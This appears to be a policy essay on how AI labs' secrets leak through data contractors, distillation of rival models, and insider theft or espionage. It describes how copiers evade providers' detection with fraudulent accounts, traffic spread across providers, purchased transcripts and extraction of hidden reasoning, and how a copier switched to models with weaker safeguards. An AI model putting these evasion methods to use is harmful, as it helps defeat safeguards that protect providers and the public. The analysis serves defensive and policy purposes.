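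The breach did little lasting damage to Mercor's business. By July the company said its annualised revenue had reached $2 billion, according to *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026). About 91 per cent of its revenue in the first half of the year came from AI model developers, though Meta had not returned as a customer, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic") (茄子, 2026). Losing one large customer is a real penalty, but a contractor with sales growing this fast has only a modest commercial reason to spend heavily on security.

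### Contractors who sell to both sides

Similar material can also reach foreign developers through ordinary sales. The six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, according to a Forbes estimate summarised in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Forbes got the figure second-hand, from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at the Chinese companies Tencent and ByteDance.

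Some of the products are reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and gets feedback. The newsletter ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold Alibaba environments for software engineering. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that environments from another American company, Surge AI, contributed heavily to improvements in two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Zhipu's GLM-4.6.

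Whether such a sale leaks a secret depends on who designed the environment. A data firm that invents an environment and sells it to everyone reveals no developer's secrets. But if an American lab worked out that a certain kind of task improves its models, and the data firm then sells a slightly altered version to a competitor, the lab's insight has leaked even though none of its files have changed hands. Forbes reported that ready-made data can save Chinese labs time on testing training approaches, much as an engineer who remembers failed experiments saves time for a new employer.

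Mercor's chief executive has confirmed that the company has Chinese clients but says they provide less than 1 per cent of revenue, and denies helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* ("AI-market billionaires fall out over Mercor") reports this reply to criticism from the founders of two competing data firms, who have their own reasons to attack Mercor. One per cent of $2 billion in annual revenue is $20 million, or 4 per cent of the estimated Chinese spending. The share may grow, because Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and wants more Chinese developers as clients, according to Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

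A developer could check for this kind of leak by including a few odd tasks with unusual answers in the material it gives a contractor. If a competitor's model later gives the same answers, the tasks have probably leaked. The test works poorly if the contractor rewrites the tasks before reselling them, and it can't detect the reuse of a general idea.

### Shared suppliers and the number of firms

Suppose ten developers each give a secret to a data firm, and each data firm has a 5 per cent chance per year of a breach that exposes everything it holds. The developers could share one firm or use ten separate firms whose breaches are independent.

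| Result in one year | Ten separate suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| At least one developer's secret leaks | 40% | 5% |
| All ten developers' secrets leak | Practically 0% | 5% |
| Average number of developers affected | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the ten secrets are different, sharing a supplier doesn't change the average loss. It makes breaches rarer but much worse, because one breach now exposes all ten secrets. If all ten developers hold the same secret, a single breach is enough to lose it, and sharing a supplier cuts the risk from 40 to 5 per cent. High overlap between developers' secrets therefore favours fewer suppliers, however many developers there are.

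In practice the advantage is smaller. A firm that holds ten developers' secrets is a more attractive target, so its risk will be higher than 5 per cent. But that risk would have to rise to 40 per cent before ten separate firms were safer for a secret that all the developers share, and a large supplier can pay for better security. Separate suppliers also aren't fully independent if they use the same software, since the malicious code in LiteLLM could have reached all ten on the same day.

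Breaking up a large developer would probably not create many new suppliers. Mercor's customers already include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as young labs such as Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI. Small labs also mostly rent from the same few cloud companies. But a breakup would multiply the number of accounts and contracts. If ten labs each use a host, a data firm and a tester, there are thirty sets of access rights to manage, even if all ten share the same three suppliers. Each smaller lab would also have fewer people to check its suppliers, a weakness that spies have long exploited in small defence subcontractors.

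Small labs also need outside investors, who want to know what they are paying for. Venture capital firms commonly refuse to sign confidentiality agreements before hearing a pitch, so founders have to decide how much to reveal. Famous founders can reveal very little. Safe Superintelligence, for example, raised $1 billion within months of its founding, without a product, largely on its founders' reputations. Less well-known founders have to reveal more, perhaps to an investor who also owns part of a competitor.

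A large developer that owns its data centres needs fewer partners, but some large developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, still rent most of their computing power. Owning data centres also makes the engineers who run them colleagues, who can often see more than a contract would allow a supplier to see. Giving an outside partner only the information it needs is a form of compartmentalisation. In the scheme of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, companies begin to check their suppliers' security at ISL3 and to divide information among suppliers at ISL4.

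Small developers may also depend on their competitors' models. A frontier developer can write its training code with its own AI, but a lab without a strong model has to send its code to someone else's. The big providers promise not to train on business customers' data. *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* (Dinneen and Vagle, 2026) finds these promises vague, because the contracts don't define "develop or improve" a service or "train" a model. Customers would also find it nearly impossible to detect a violation, since only the provider knows what data went into its models.

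Dinneen and Vagle found no evidence on whether providers exploit this information, and a provider that did so would risk its reputation with every other customer. But a lab that refuses to share the information may have to give up the best tools. When Dinneen and Vagle wrote in August 2026, Anthropic, citing safety work, did not offer its leading model, Fable 5, to organisations that required it to store none of their data. A small lab that used the model to write its training code therefore had to let a competitor keep a copy of what it sent.

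## Leaks through training on another company's model outputs

A small lab that sends its code to a competitor's model gives away some of its own secrets. The competitor gives something away too, because the lab could train its own model on the answers (distillation). Since February 2026, American AI companies and three US agencies have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an enormous scale. There is good evidence that they did this, but much less evidence about how much it helped them.

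### How distillation works

The copier picks a skill, such as repairing faulty software, and prepares thousands of tasks that require it. It sends the tasks to the stronger model (the teacher) and saves the answers. It filters out bad answers, for example by running each repaired program to see whether it works, and then trains its own model (the student) on the remaining pairs of tasks and answers.

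Training goes one token, meaning a word or part of a word, at a time. The student gives every possible next token a probability q, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce its error. If p stands for the teacher's own probabilities, there are two ways to measure that error:

error from the teacher's probabilities = −Σ p log q

error from the teacher's text = −log q(the token the teacher chose)

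Google researchers introduced the first version of distillation, which trains the student on the teacher's probabilities for each next word, in 2015. Most of what people now call distillation is the second version, which trains the student on text the teacher has written, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that "synthetic data" would be a better name for it. Suppose the teacher has a 70 per cent chance of writing "cache" next, a 20 per cent chance of "buffer" and a 10 per cent chance of "queue". The teacher's owner can train the student on all three probabilities at once, while a customer sees one word and has to ask many times to learn the rest. Averaged over many answers, the student's error measured against the teacher's words equals its error measured against the probabilities, so the student learns the same thing from text, but more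 slowly.

Copiers also ask the teacher to grade answers, write new tasks or clean up data. They most want the reasoning trace, the working a model writes before its answer, because a student can learn a method from it. Providers therefore hide or summarise these traces, and copiers keep looking for ways to extract them.

The student model doesn't receive the teacher's weights, architecture or training code. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said distillation can't steal a model wholesale, though it can let a developer speed up or skip parts of training. The developer still needs chips, engineers and a decent model to start from. It also has to blend the new data with its own. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, call this a research challenge because the resulting model doesn't always improve.

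Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the teacher model's safeguards against misuse don't carry over to the student. It also reports that, in Anthropic's own experiments, distilling a frontier model helped a student towards dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even when the collected answers contained little about either subject. If that holds generally, a provider can't contain a hacking capability just by refusing questions about hacking.

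### When copying breaks the rules

Much distillation is lawful and routine. Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and academics distil commercial models for research. OpenAI and Google Cloud offer distillation services to customers. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines Lab used answers from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling.

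Thinking Machines could not have done the same with GPT or Claude, because the providers' terms forbid customers from using the models' answers to build competing models. A developer that does so anyway breaches its contract, and also commits fraud if it uses fake identities or stolen payment cards. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a developer there breaks the rules just by using the model. It is unsettled whether distillation is also trade secret theft. Toner thinks it might be if it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data, but a court would have to accept that extracting a secret from answers sold to the public counts as improper means.

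### The disclosures of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic traced the exchanges through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. MiniMax accounted for almost four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 1 per cent. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

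Anthropic's September report covers seven Chinese developers and gives much larger counts.

| Developer | Exchanges in the February account | Exchanges in the September account |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | Not included | Over 151 million, May to July |
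| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Not included | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not included | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The seventh developer, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* cautions that these are one company's allegations about its competitors. They also cover different periods, and not every exchange is a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, saving at least some for training. This also leaked secrets to Anthropic, which says the requests it received included surveillance footage from a user with likely links to the Chinese military.

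OpenAI also disclosed a distillation campaign against its models on 30 September. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for the core of the activity but published no evidence for this.

The US government had made its most detailed accusation three weeks earlier, on 8 September, after a White House memo on the subject in April. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million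 training figure misleading because it left out the cost of acquiring distilled data.

The agencies wrote that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker charge than state direction. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies offered no direct evidence that the state directed it.

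Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, long after the original R1 and V3, so at most they helped with later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had released publicly. These problems are a reason to treat the model-by-model lists with care, though they don't refute the main charge.

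China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as neutral and common, said American companies distil Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance. Stan (2026) notes in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that it answered none of the allegations about particular companies. The six companies didn't respond to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

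The ministry is right that American companies also train on other companies' model outputs, as Inkling shows. But Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 for others to use, while Anthropic had forbidden what Moonshot allegedly did with Claude.

### Why volume per account is a weak signal

The February campaigns sent sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, or about 670 per account. Anthropic didn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but if an average account ran for a month, it sent about 22 requests a day. A programmer with a coding agent can easily send several hundred a day. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Johnson and Freifeld, 2026) gives figures from Anthropic showing that other campaigns varied widely.

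| Campaign in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests, 10 days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 |

A limit on volume would have caught Alibaba on its busiest day but missed the accounts that sent OpenAI two prompts a day. It would also flag many honest customers. Suppose a provider has 10 million honest accounts, and 2 per cent of them, or 200,000, send more than 500 requests a month. If 18,000 of the 24,000 fraudulent accounts also pass that mark, about eleven of every twelve flagged accounts would be honest. The agencies advise providers to give suspected copiers subtly worse answers without telling them, but most of those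 answers would then go to honest paying customers.

Patterns across accounts are more revealing. In Anthropic's example, a request for expert data analysis is harmless by itself but suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Shared payment details and synchronised timing help link the accounts. Even this fails when a developer buys transcripts from a reseller, as SenseTime did, because the prompts came from real users with ordinary questions, and the provider would have to detect the reseller instead.

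### How much distillation explains

The three agencies infer from the "sheer scale" of the campaigns that distillation is central to Chinese development. That inference is shaky, because the data was cheap and the amount the companies requested doesn't show how much their models improved. The data was probably of some use, since the companies rebuilt their access after every ban and switched to a new model within a day. CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of American models they distil.

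DeepSeek itself published some of the best evidence that distillation can work well. Its January 2025 paper on R1 compared two copies of a mid-sized Qwen model, one trained by large-scale reinforcement learning and the other on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the first copy scored 47 per cent and the second 73 per cent. So a weak model can gain a great deal from fewer examples than the recent campaigns collected. But DeepSeek owned R1 and could see its full reasoning, and the second copy was still weaker than R1.

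Toner doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers follow so closely. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, considers it a good way to get a model to start reasoning but far from the main driver of progress. Lambert argues that the attention to distillation hides the importance of reinforcement-learning environments, which followers can buy. A developer also needs chips to train on the outputs it collects and to run reinforcement learning afterwards.

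Both sides have a stake in this argument. According to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with the accused companies, championed the investigation behind the advisory. Beijing wants credit for its developers' progress.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing how much a model gained from Claude's answers with how much its developer would lose without them. The two differ because the developer can train on other models' answers instead. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects strong open-weight models to make access to Claude or GPT less necessary for distillation. Suppose Claude's answers raised a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by 10 points, and an open-weight model's answers would have raised it by 8. At 14 points a year, training on Claude's answers gave the model almost nine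 months of progress, but losing access to Claude would set its developer back less than two months.

A controlled experiment could measure both quantities. Researchers would train copies of one base model with the same computing power, one on data the developer could make for itself, one on an open-weight teacher's answers and one on a closed teacher's answers, then compare them on private tests. The experiment would need to run near frontier scale, because a small student gains more from a teacher than a model that nearly matches the teacher does. Anthropic reports a "significant uplift" from distillation in its own research but gives no figures that would settle the matter. For models already on the market, the deciding evidence is the developers' own training records, which show what data went in and how scores changed at each stage.

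Without those records, the next best evidence is a natural experiment. If a provider closes off access, developers that relied on it should slow down more than those that didn't. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent labs and milder for big technology companies with their own data. Export controls on chips complicate the comparison because they affect some of the same developers at the same time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind in December, after OpenAI had shut down the July campaign. This is slight evidence against heavy dependence, though the model could have learned from answers that Moonshot collected earlier.

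Copiers can't collect a model's answers until they have access to it, which limits how much time distillation can save them. If a company uses a model internally for two months before selling access, and a copier then spends one month collecting answers and two months training on them, U is 2 and L is 3 in the formula T = min(D, L + U). Containment time is therefore at most five months. A rival that would have needed twelve months on its own saves seven, and one that would have needed six saves one.

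Developers can prevent this leak by not selling the model. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale and has seen no attempts to distil it. But within four months of Mythos Preview's launch, Kimi K3 could break into the same simulated network. Its developer, Moonshot, did not need Mythos Preview's outputs for this, although the three agencies allege that it trained Kimi K3 partly on the outputs of Claude Fable 5, a related model that was on sale.

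### One provider or several

A company that wants to copy a skill several models have can take it from whichever provider guards it least. According to Anthropic, Zhipu did this in 2026. It first tried to distil the hacking skills of Fable 5, but that model's safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

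Suppose each of n comparable providers independently has an 80 per cent chance of stopping a given campaign. The chance that at least one fails is then 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

| Comparable providers | Chance that at least one fails | Share of the traffic each sees, if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% |
| 2 | 36% | 50% |
| 5 | 67% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 10% |

Five providers would each need about a 96 per cent chance of preventing a leak to be as safe together as one provider with an 80 per cent chance. This assumes that they succeed or fail independently, which probably makes several providers look worse than they are. OpenAI found that other companies' models had the same weakness as its own, so a technique may work on all of them or on none. If providers with an 80 per cent chance all succeeded or failed together, the risk would stay at 20 per cent however many there were.

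The last column of the table matters because providers detect copying by spotting patterns across accounts. If a provider needs to see 1,000 linked accounts to recognise a campaign, and a copier spreads 3,000 accounts evenly over five providers, each provider sees only 600. The agencies say Chinese companies deliberately spread their traffic this way. Providers can partly make up for this by sharing information. OpenAI shared details of the July campaign through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but antitrust law may limit how much competitors can share.

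A single provider would see all of this traffic. It could also require strict identity checks without losing customers to a competitor with looser ones, whereas Toner notes that companies now have to weigh protection against easy access. But every copier would target that provider, and a method it failed to notice would expose the best model available. It would also have no competitors to warn it, whereas Anthropic based some of its February attributions partly on what other companies had seen on their own platforms.

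Company size also has opposing effects. A campaign of 24,000 accounts is hard to notice among 10 million honest customers, but among 100,000 it would be almost a fifth of all accounts and easy to spot. However, the smaller company would have fewer investigators to trace those accounts to a particular developer, and it would lose a larger share of its sales by banning them.

The number of comparable providers depends on the skill. If one company is far ahead in hacking, a copier that wants the best model for it has only one target, even if many weaker models are on sale. Breaking up that company would immediately create more targets if each successor kept the leading model and sold access to it. With ten successors, a copier could train on the same model's outputs through whichever company had the weakest safeguards. Successors with a tenth of the computing power might later fall behind and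 have less worth copying. If the copier released the weights of the model it trained, other developers could distil that model without using an American provider.

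## Leaks through theft and espionage

Keeping a model off the market prevents others from training on its outputs, but thieves can still target the weights, the code and what the staff know. These thieves range from hobbyists to intelligence services, and defences that stop a hobbyist may be useless against a state.

### Five grades of attacker

RAND's scale of operational capacity grades attackers by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adopted it from an earlier RAND study of model weights.

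| Grade | Staff | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
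| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

Attackers in the top two grades, OC4 and OC5, can also use state powers, such as legal cover and the interception of communications. The most capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. A frontier developer should therefore expect routine OC4 attempts, but it will face an OC5 operation only if it is among some state's most important targets worldwide.

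An insider has far less money than a criminal gang but starts with access to the secrets. RAND puts both in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment.

The figures for staff and budgets will need revising as AI does more of the hacking. A lone amateur who can run a model like Claude Mythos Preview is no longer limited to an amateur's skills, but still lacks the legal protection a state gives its hackers and the people it recruits inside the company.

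### Forty-four routes to a secret

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which an attacker could obtain an algorithmic insight, and sort them into nine categories.

| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Exploiting software that the company hasn't updated |
| Misusing passwords and accounts | 3 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
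| Breaking the access controls | 2 | Exploiting a flaw in the login system |
| Going round the access controls | 2 | Finding a less secure copy of the data |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Getting secrets out through a coding assistant |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |
| Surveillance and network access | 9 | Eavesdropping on a meeting |
| Physical access | 9 | Removing a storage device from an office |
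| Suppliers | 4 | Tampering with code that the company builds on |

A real attack usually combines several of these routes. Most of them also apply to weights, but six are new, and five of those six depend on watching, overhearing or questioning people, or on approaching former staff.

The ratings come from the judgement of 20 experts. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten took part separately. They gave yes-or-no answers on whether each grade of attacker could use a route and whether defences could block it. The researchers turned the pooled answers into scores from 1 to 5, then looked for places where the attack scored higher than the defence. A high attack score means that many of the experts thought the attack feasible, not that such attacks happen often. With only 20 experts, one changed answer shifts the share answering yes by 5 percentage points.

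The participants consistently ranked human intelligence (gathering information from people) as the most serious threat. Much of their concern was about employees accidentally saying too much at a conference or a party, which is hard to prevent with technical controls.

They also judged several routes feasible even for an OC1 attacker: exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, former employees, tricking staff, and tampering with open-source software. These work mainly because of defenders' lapses. The malicious code in LiteLLM is an example of software tampering, though the group behind it was not amateur. Tampering with hardware is much harder for less capable attackers because it requires access to factories or a long physical presence.

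A company's own AI tools can also expose secrets that it restricts to certain teams. For example, a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show one team's secrets to an employee on another team. Even if that employee is honest, this raises the risk of theft, because each person who learns a secret is another person a spy could approach.

### The theft of Google's files

The best-documented insider theft at an AI developer was at Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined in 2019, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, its network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

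Around June 2022 Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer at a young Chinese company, which Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) names as Rongshu. By early 2023 he was setting up his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, while still at Google. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he copied the files to his own computer. Police arrested him in March 2024.

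The files, like the large training pipeline described earlier, were hard to use without people who knew the system. Ding also offered investors that expertise, telling them he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*.

The arrest came about 22 months after the first uploads, which is more than twice the longest lead estimated from today's tests. Google detected the copying and reported it, but anyone who had received the files in the first month would have had ample time to use them.

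In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The jury deliberated for three hours after an 11-day trial (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). His lawyers had argued that a bad employee isn't necessarily a criminal. Jurors said afterwards that the kind of information he took and the way he took it had persuaded them (Miller, *US jurors convict former Google engineer based on data taken*, 2026).

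On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven espionage convictions and upheld the seven for theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he rejected the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

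Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Business Today puts the fine at $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Prosecutors can also appeal the acquittal, but they would need to show that a reasonable jury could have convicted on this evidence.

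### Proving that a state was involved

Prosecutors had some evidence pointing to the Chinese state. Ding cited China's national AI policies to investors, and in late 2023 he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he planned to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he meant to help two state-controlled entities. The judge found this evidence insufficient. The timing may have weakened the case, because Ding finished uploading the files months before he applied to the programme.

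The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that prosecutors usually prove intent to help a foreign government through messages, payments or a documented relationship. A competent intelligence service tries to leave no such evidence. Courts will therefore tend to convict careless spies, so the number of convictions is a poor guide to how much states steal.

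The US government then used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which doesn't require a link to a state. The Act covers foreign people and companies that take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets. On 19 October the government sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm that had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). It had first used the Act in February, against a Russian broker of stolen cyber tools, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

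| Measure | What the government has to establish | Result in Ding's case |
|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage charge | Theft, and intent or knowledge that it would benefit a foreign government | Judge acquitted on all seven counts |
| Trade secret theft charge | Theft of a trade secret | Seven convictions, under appeal |
| Sanctions | That a foreign party took part in or benefited from significant theft | Five Chinese entities |

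The sanctions block the entities' property and prohibit most transactions with them, according to *October 19, 2026* (2026), a post on Mr. Sanctions, a blog that reproduces Treasury notices. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China strongly opposed the sanctions. The sanctions make investing in stolen technology less attractive, but they came almost three years after Ding copied the files to his computer and can't recover those files.

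Estimating the number of leaks doesn't require proof beyond reasonable doubt, because each suspected case can be weighted by its probability. If an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a set of stolen files reached a foreign state, it makes sense to count the case as 0.3 of a leak. Counting only proven cases would treat it as zero.

### Huawei and the false AI insiders

On 24 November 2026, a jury in Brooklyn convicted the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud and conspiracy to steal trade secrets (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*). The victims included Cisco, Motorola Solutions and T-Mobile, and the technology was mostly for telephone and computer networks, not AI.

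The alleged methods were simple. Prosecutors said Huawei had sold routers containing a competitor's source code. They also alleged two acts that required no hacking skill: one person working for the company slipped into a competitor's trade-show booth to photograph circuits, and another took a robotic arm out of a competitor's lab to measure it.

The jury acquitted Huawei of conspiring to obstruct justice and of racketeering conspiracy, the charge prosecutors had used to portray theft as the way the whole company operated. Huawei's lawyers blamed isolated wrongdoing by a few of its more than 200,000 employees and said much of the material was already public. The jury evidently didn't accept that as a complete defence, since it convicted the company of conspiracy to steal. The verdict doesn't support the claim that Huawei owed its growth to crime, or establish whether the Chinese state directed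 any of the thefts.

The case against Huawei has moved far too slowly to protect a lead of a few months. The Cisco code turned up in Huawei's products more than two decades ago, and the United States announced the first charges in 2019. The judge will not sentence Huawei until September 2027, and the company plans to appeal.

Spies also pose as people their targets trust. In February 2026 hackers pretended to be a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for comments on the military use of Claude. From July they posed as two former American officials. Some later messages carried malware or asked for passwords (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). The security firm Proofpoint linked the group to China through its malware, servers and choice of targets. China has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking.

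This campaign is weak evidence of technology theft. The hackers approached fewer than ten people, all policy experts, and Proofpoint concluded that the hackers wanted to learn how the United States makes AI policy. But the same trick costs very little and would also work on a researcher who gets a message from someone posing as a colleague.

OpenAI may have had a more direct case. Prosecutors accuse a former engineer on its product team of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that a court kept the engineer in custody in October after prosecutors pointed to "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia". The accusation is unproven, and ties to a country don't show that its government was involved.

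### Aschenbrenner's warning and the record since

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called Situational Awareness. One warned that the leading American labs protected their secrets little better than an ordinary start-up would. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or compartmentalization, and that a spy could learn a lot at San Francisco parties or by looking through office windows. He predicted that the labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

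He thought that stealing insights was the more urgent danger and that stealing weights would matter more once models could do AI research. He estimated that a full set of stolen insights could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, a tenfold reduction takes a little over two years. His estimate therefore assumes that American companies could otherwise stay years ahead. Today's measured leads are much smaller, though leaks may already have reduced them.

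Aschenbrenner's deadline passed in June 2026. Ding's thefts fit his warning, but they happened before it, as did the 2023 break-in at OpenAI, and he cited Ding's arrest as probably "just the tip of the iceberg". The Mercor breach came later, but it hasn't been proven to have leaked a lab's methods, and the Chinese distillation campaigns went through customer accounts. In none of these cases is a foreign state confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights or a major training method.

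That silence is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an analyst began with a 50 per cent belief that a state had stolen a major insight, and thinks such a theft has only a 20 per cent chance of becoming public within two years. If no case becomes public, the belief should fall only to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 44 per cent

The essay also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who made the more extreme assumption that China was already downloading all American AI research every night. The persistent gap between Chinese and American models is only slight evidence against this, because a shortage of chips could keep China behind even if it had all the research.

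Basic security has probably improved since 2024. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already follow the practices in RAND's two lowest levels of protection. Stopping theft by leading states would take far stronger security, and RAND and Aschenbrenner agree that companies would probably need the government's help.

### Risk per company and risk per employee

There are too few frontier developers to calculate a reliable theft rate by company size, so the closest evidence comes from businesses in general. In the British government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey for 2025, 43 per cent of all businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous year, compared with 67 per cent of medium-sized businesses (50 to 249 employees) and 74 per cent of large ones.

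A larger company is therefore more likely to have an incident, but only slightly, given how many more people it employs. Comparing the risks requires converting the percentages to rates. If incidents occur at random, a company with a probability p of at least one incident in a year averages −ln(1 − p) incidents per year. The table assumes a medium-sized company has 100 people and a large one has 1,000.

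| Measure | 100 employees | 1,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one incident in a year | 67% | 74% |
| Implied rate per company | 1.11 | 1.35 |
| Implied rate per 100 employees | 1.11 | 0.13 |

The larger firm has about a fifth more incidents than the smaller one, but only about an eighth as many per employee. If the company of 1,000 splits into ten companies of 100 and all ten have the secret, the number of incidents that could expose it rises about eightfold. If only one of the ten has it, the number is about 18 per cent lower than before the split.

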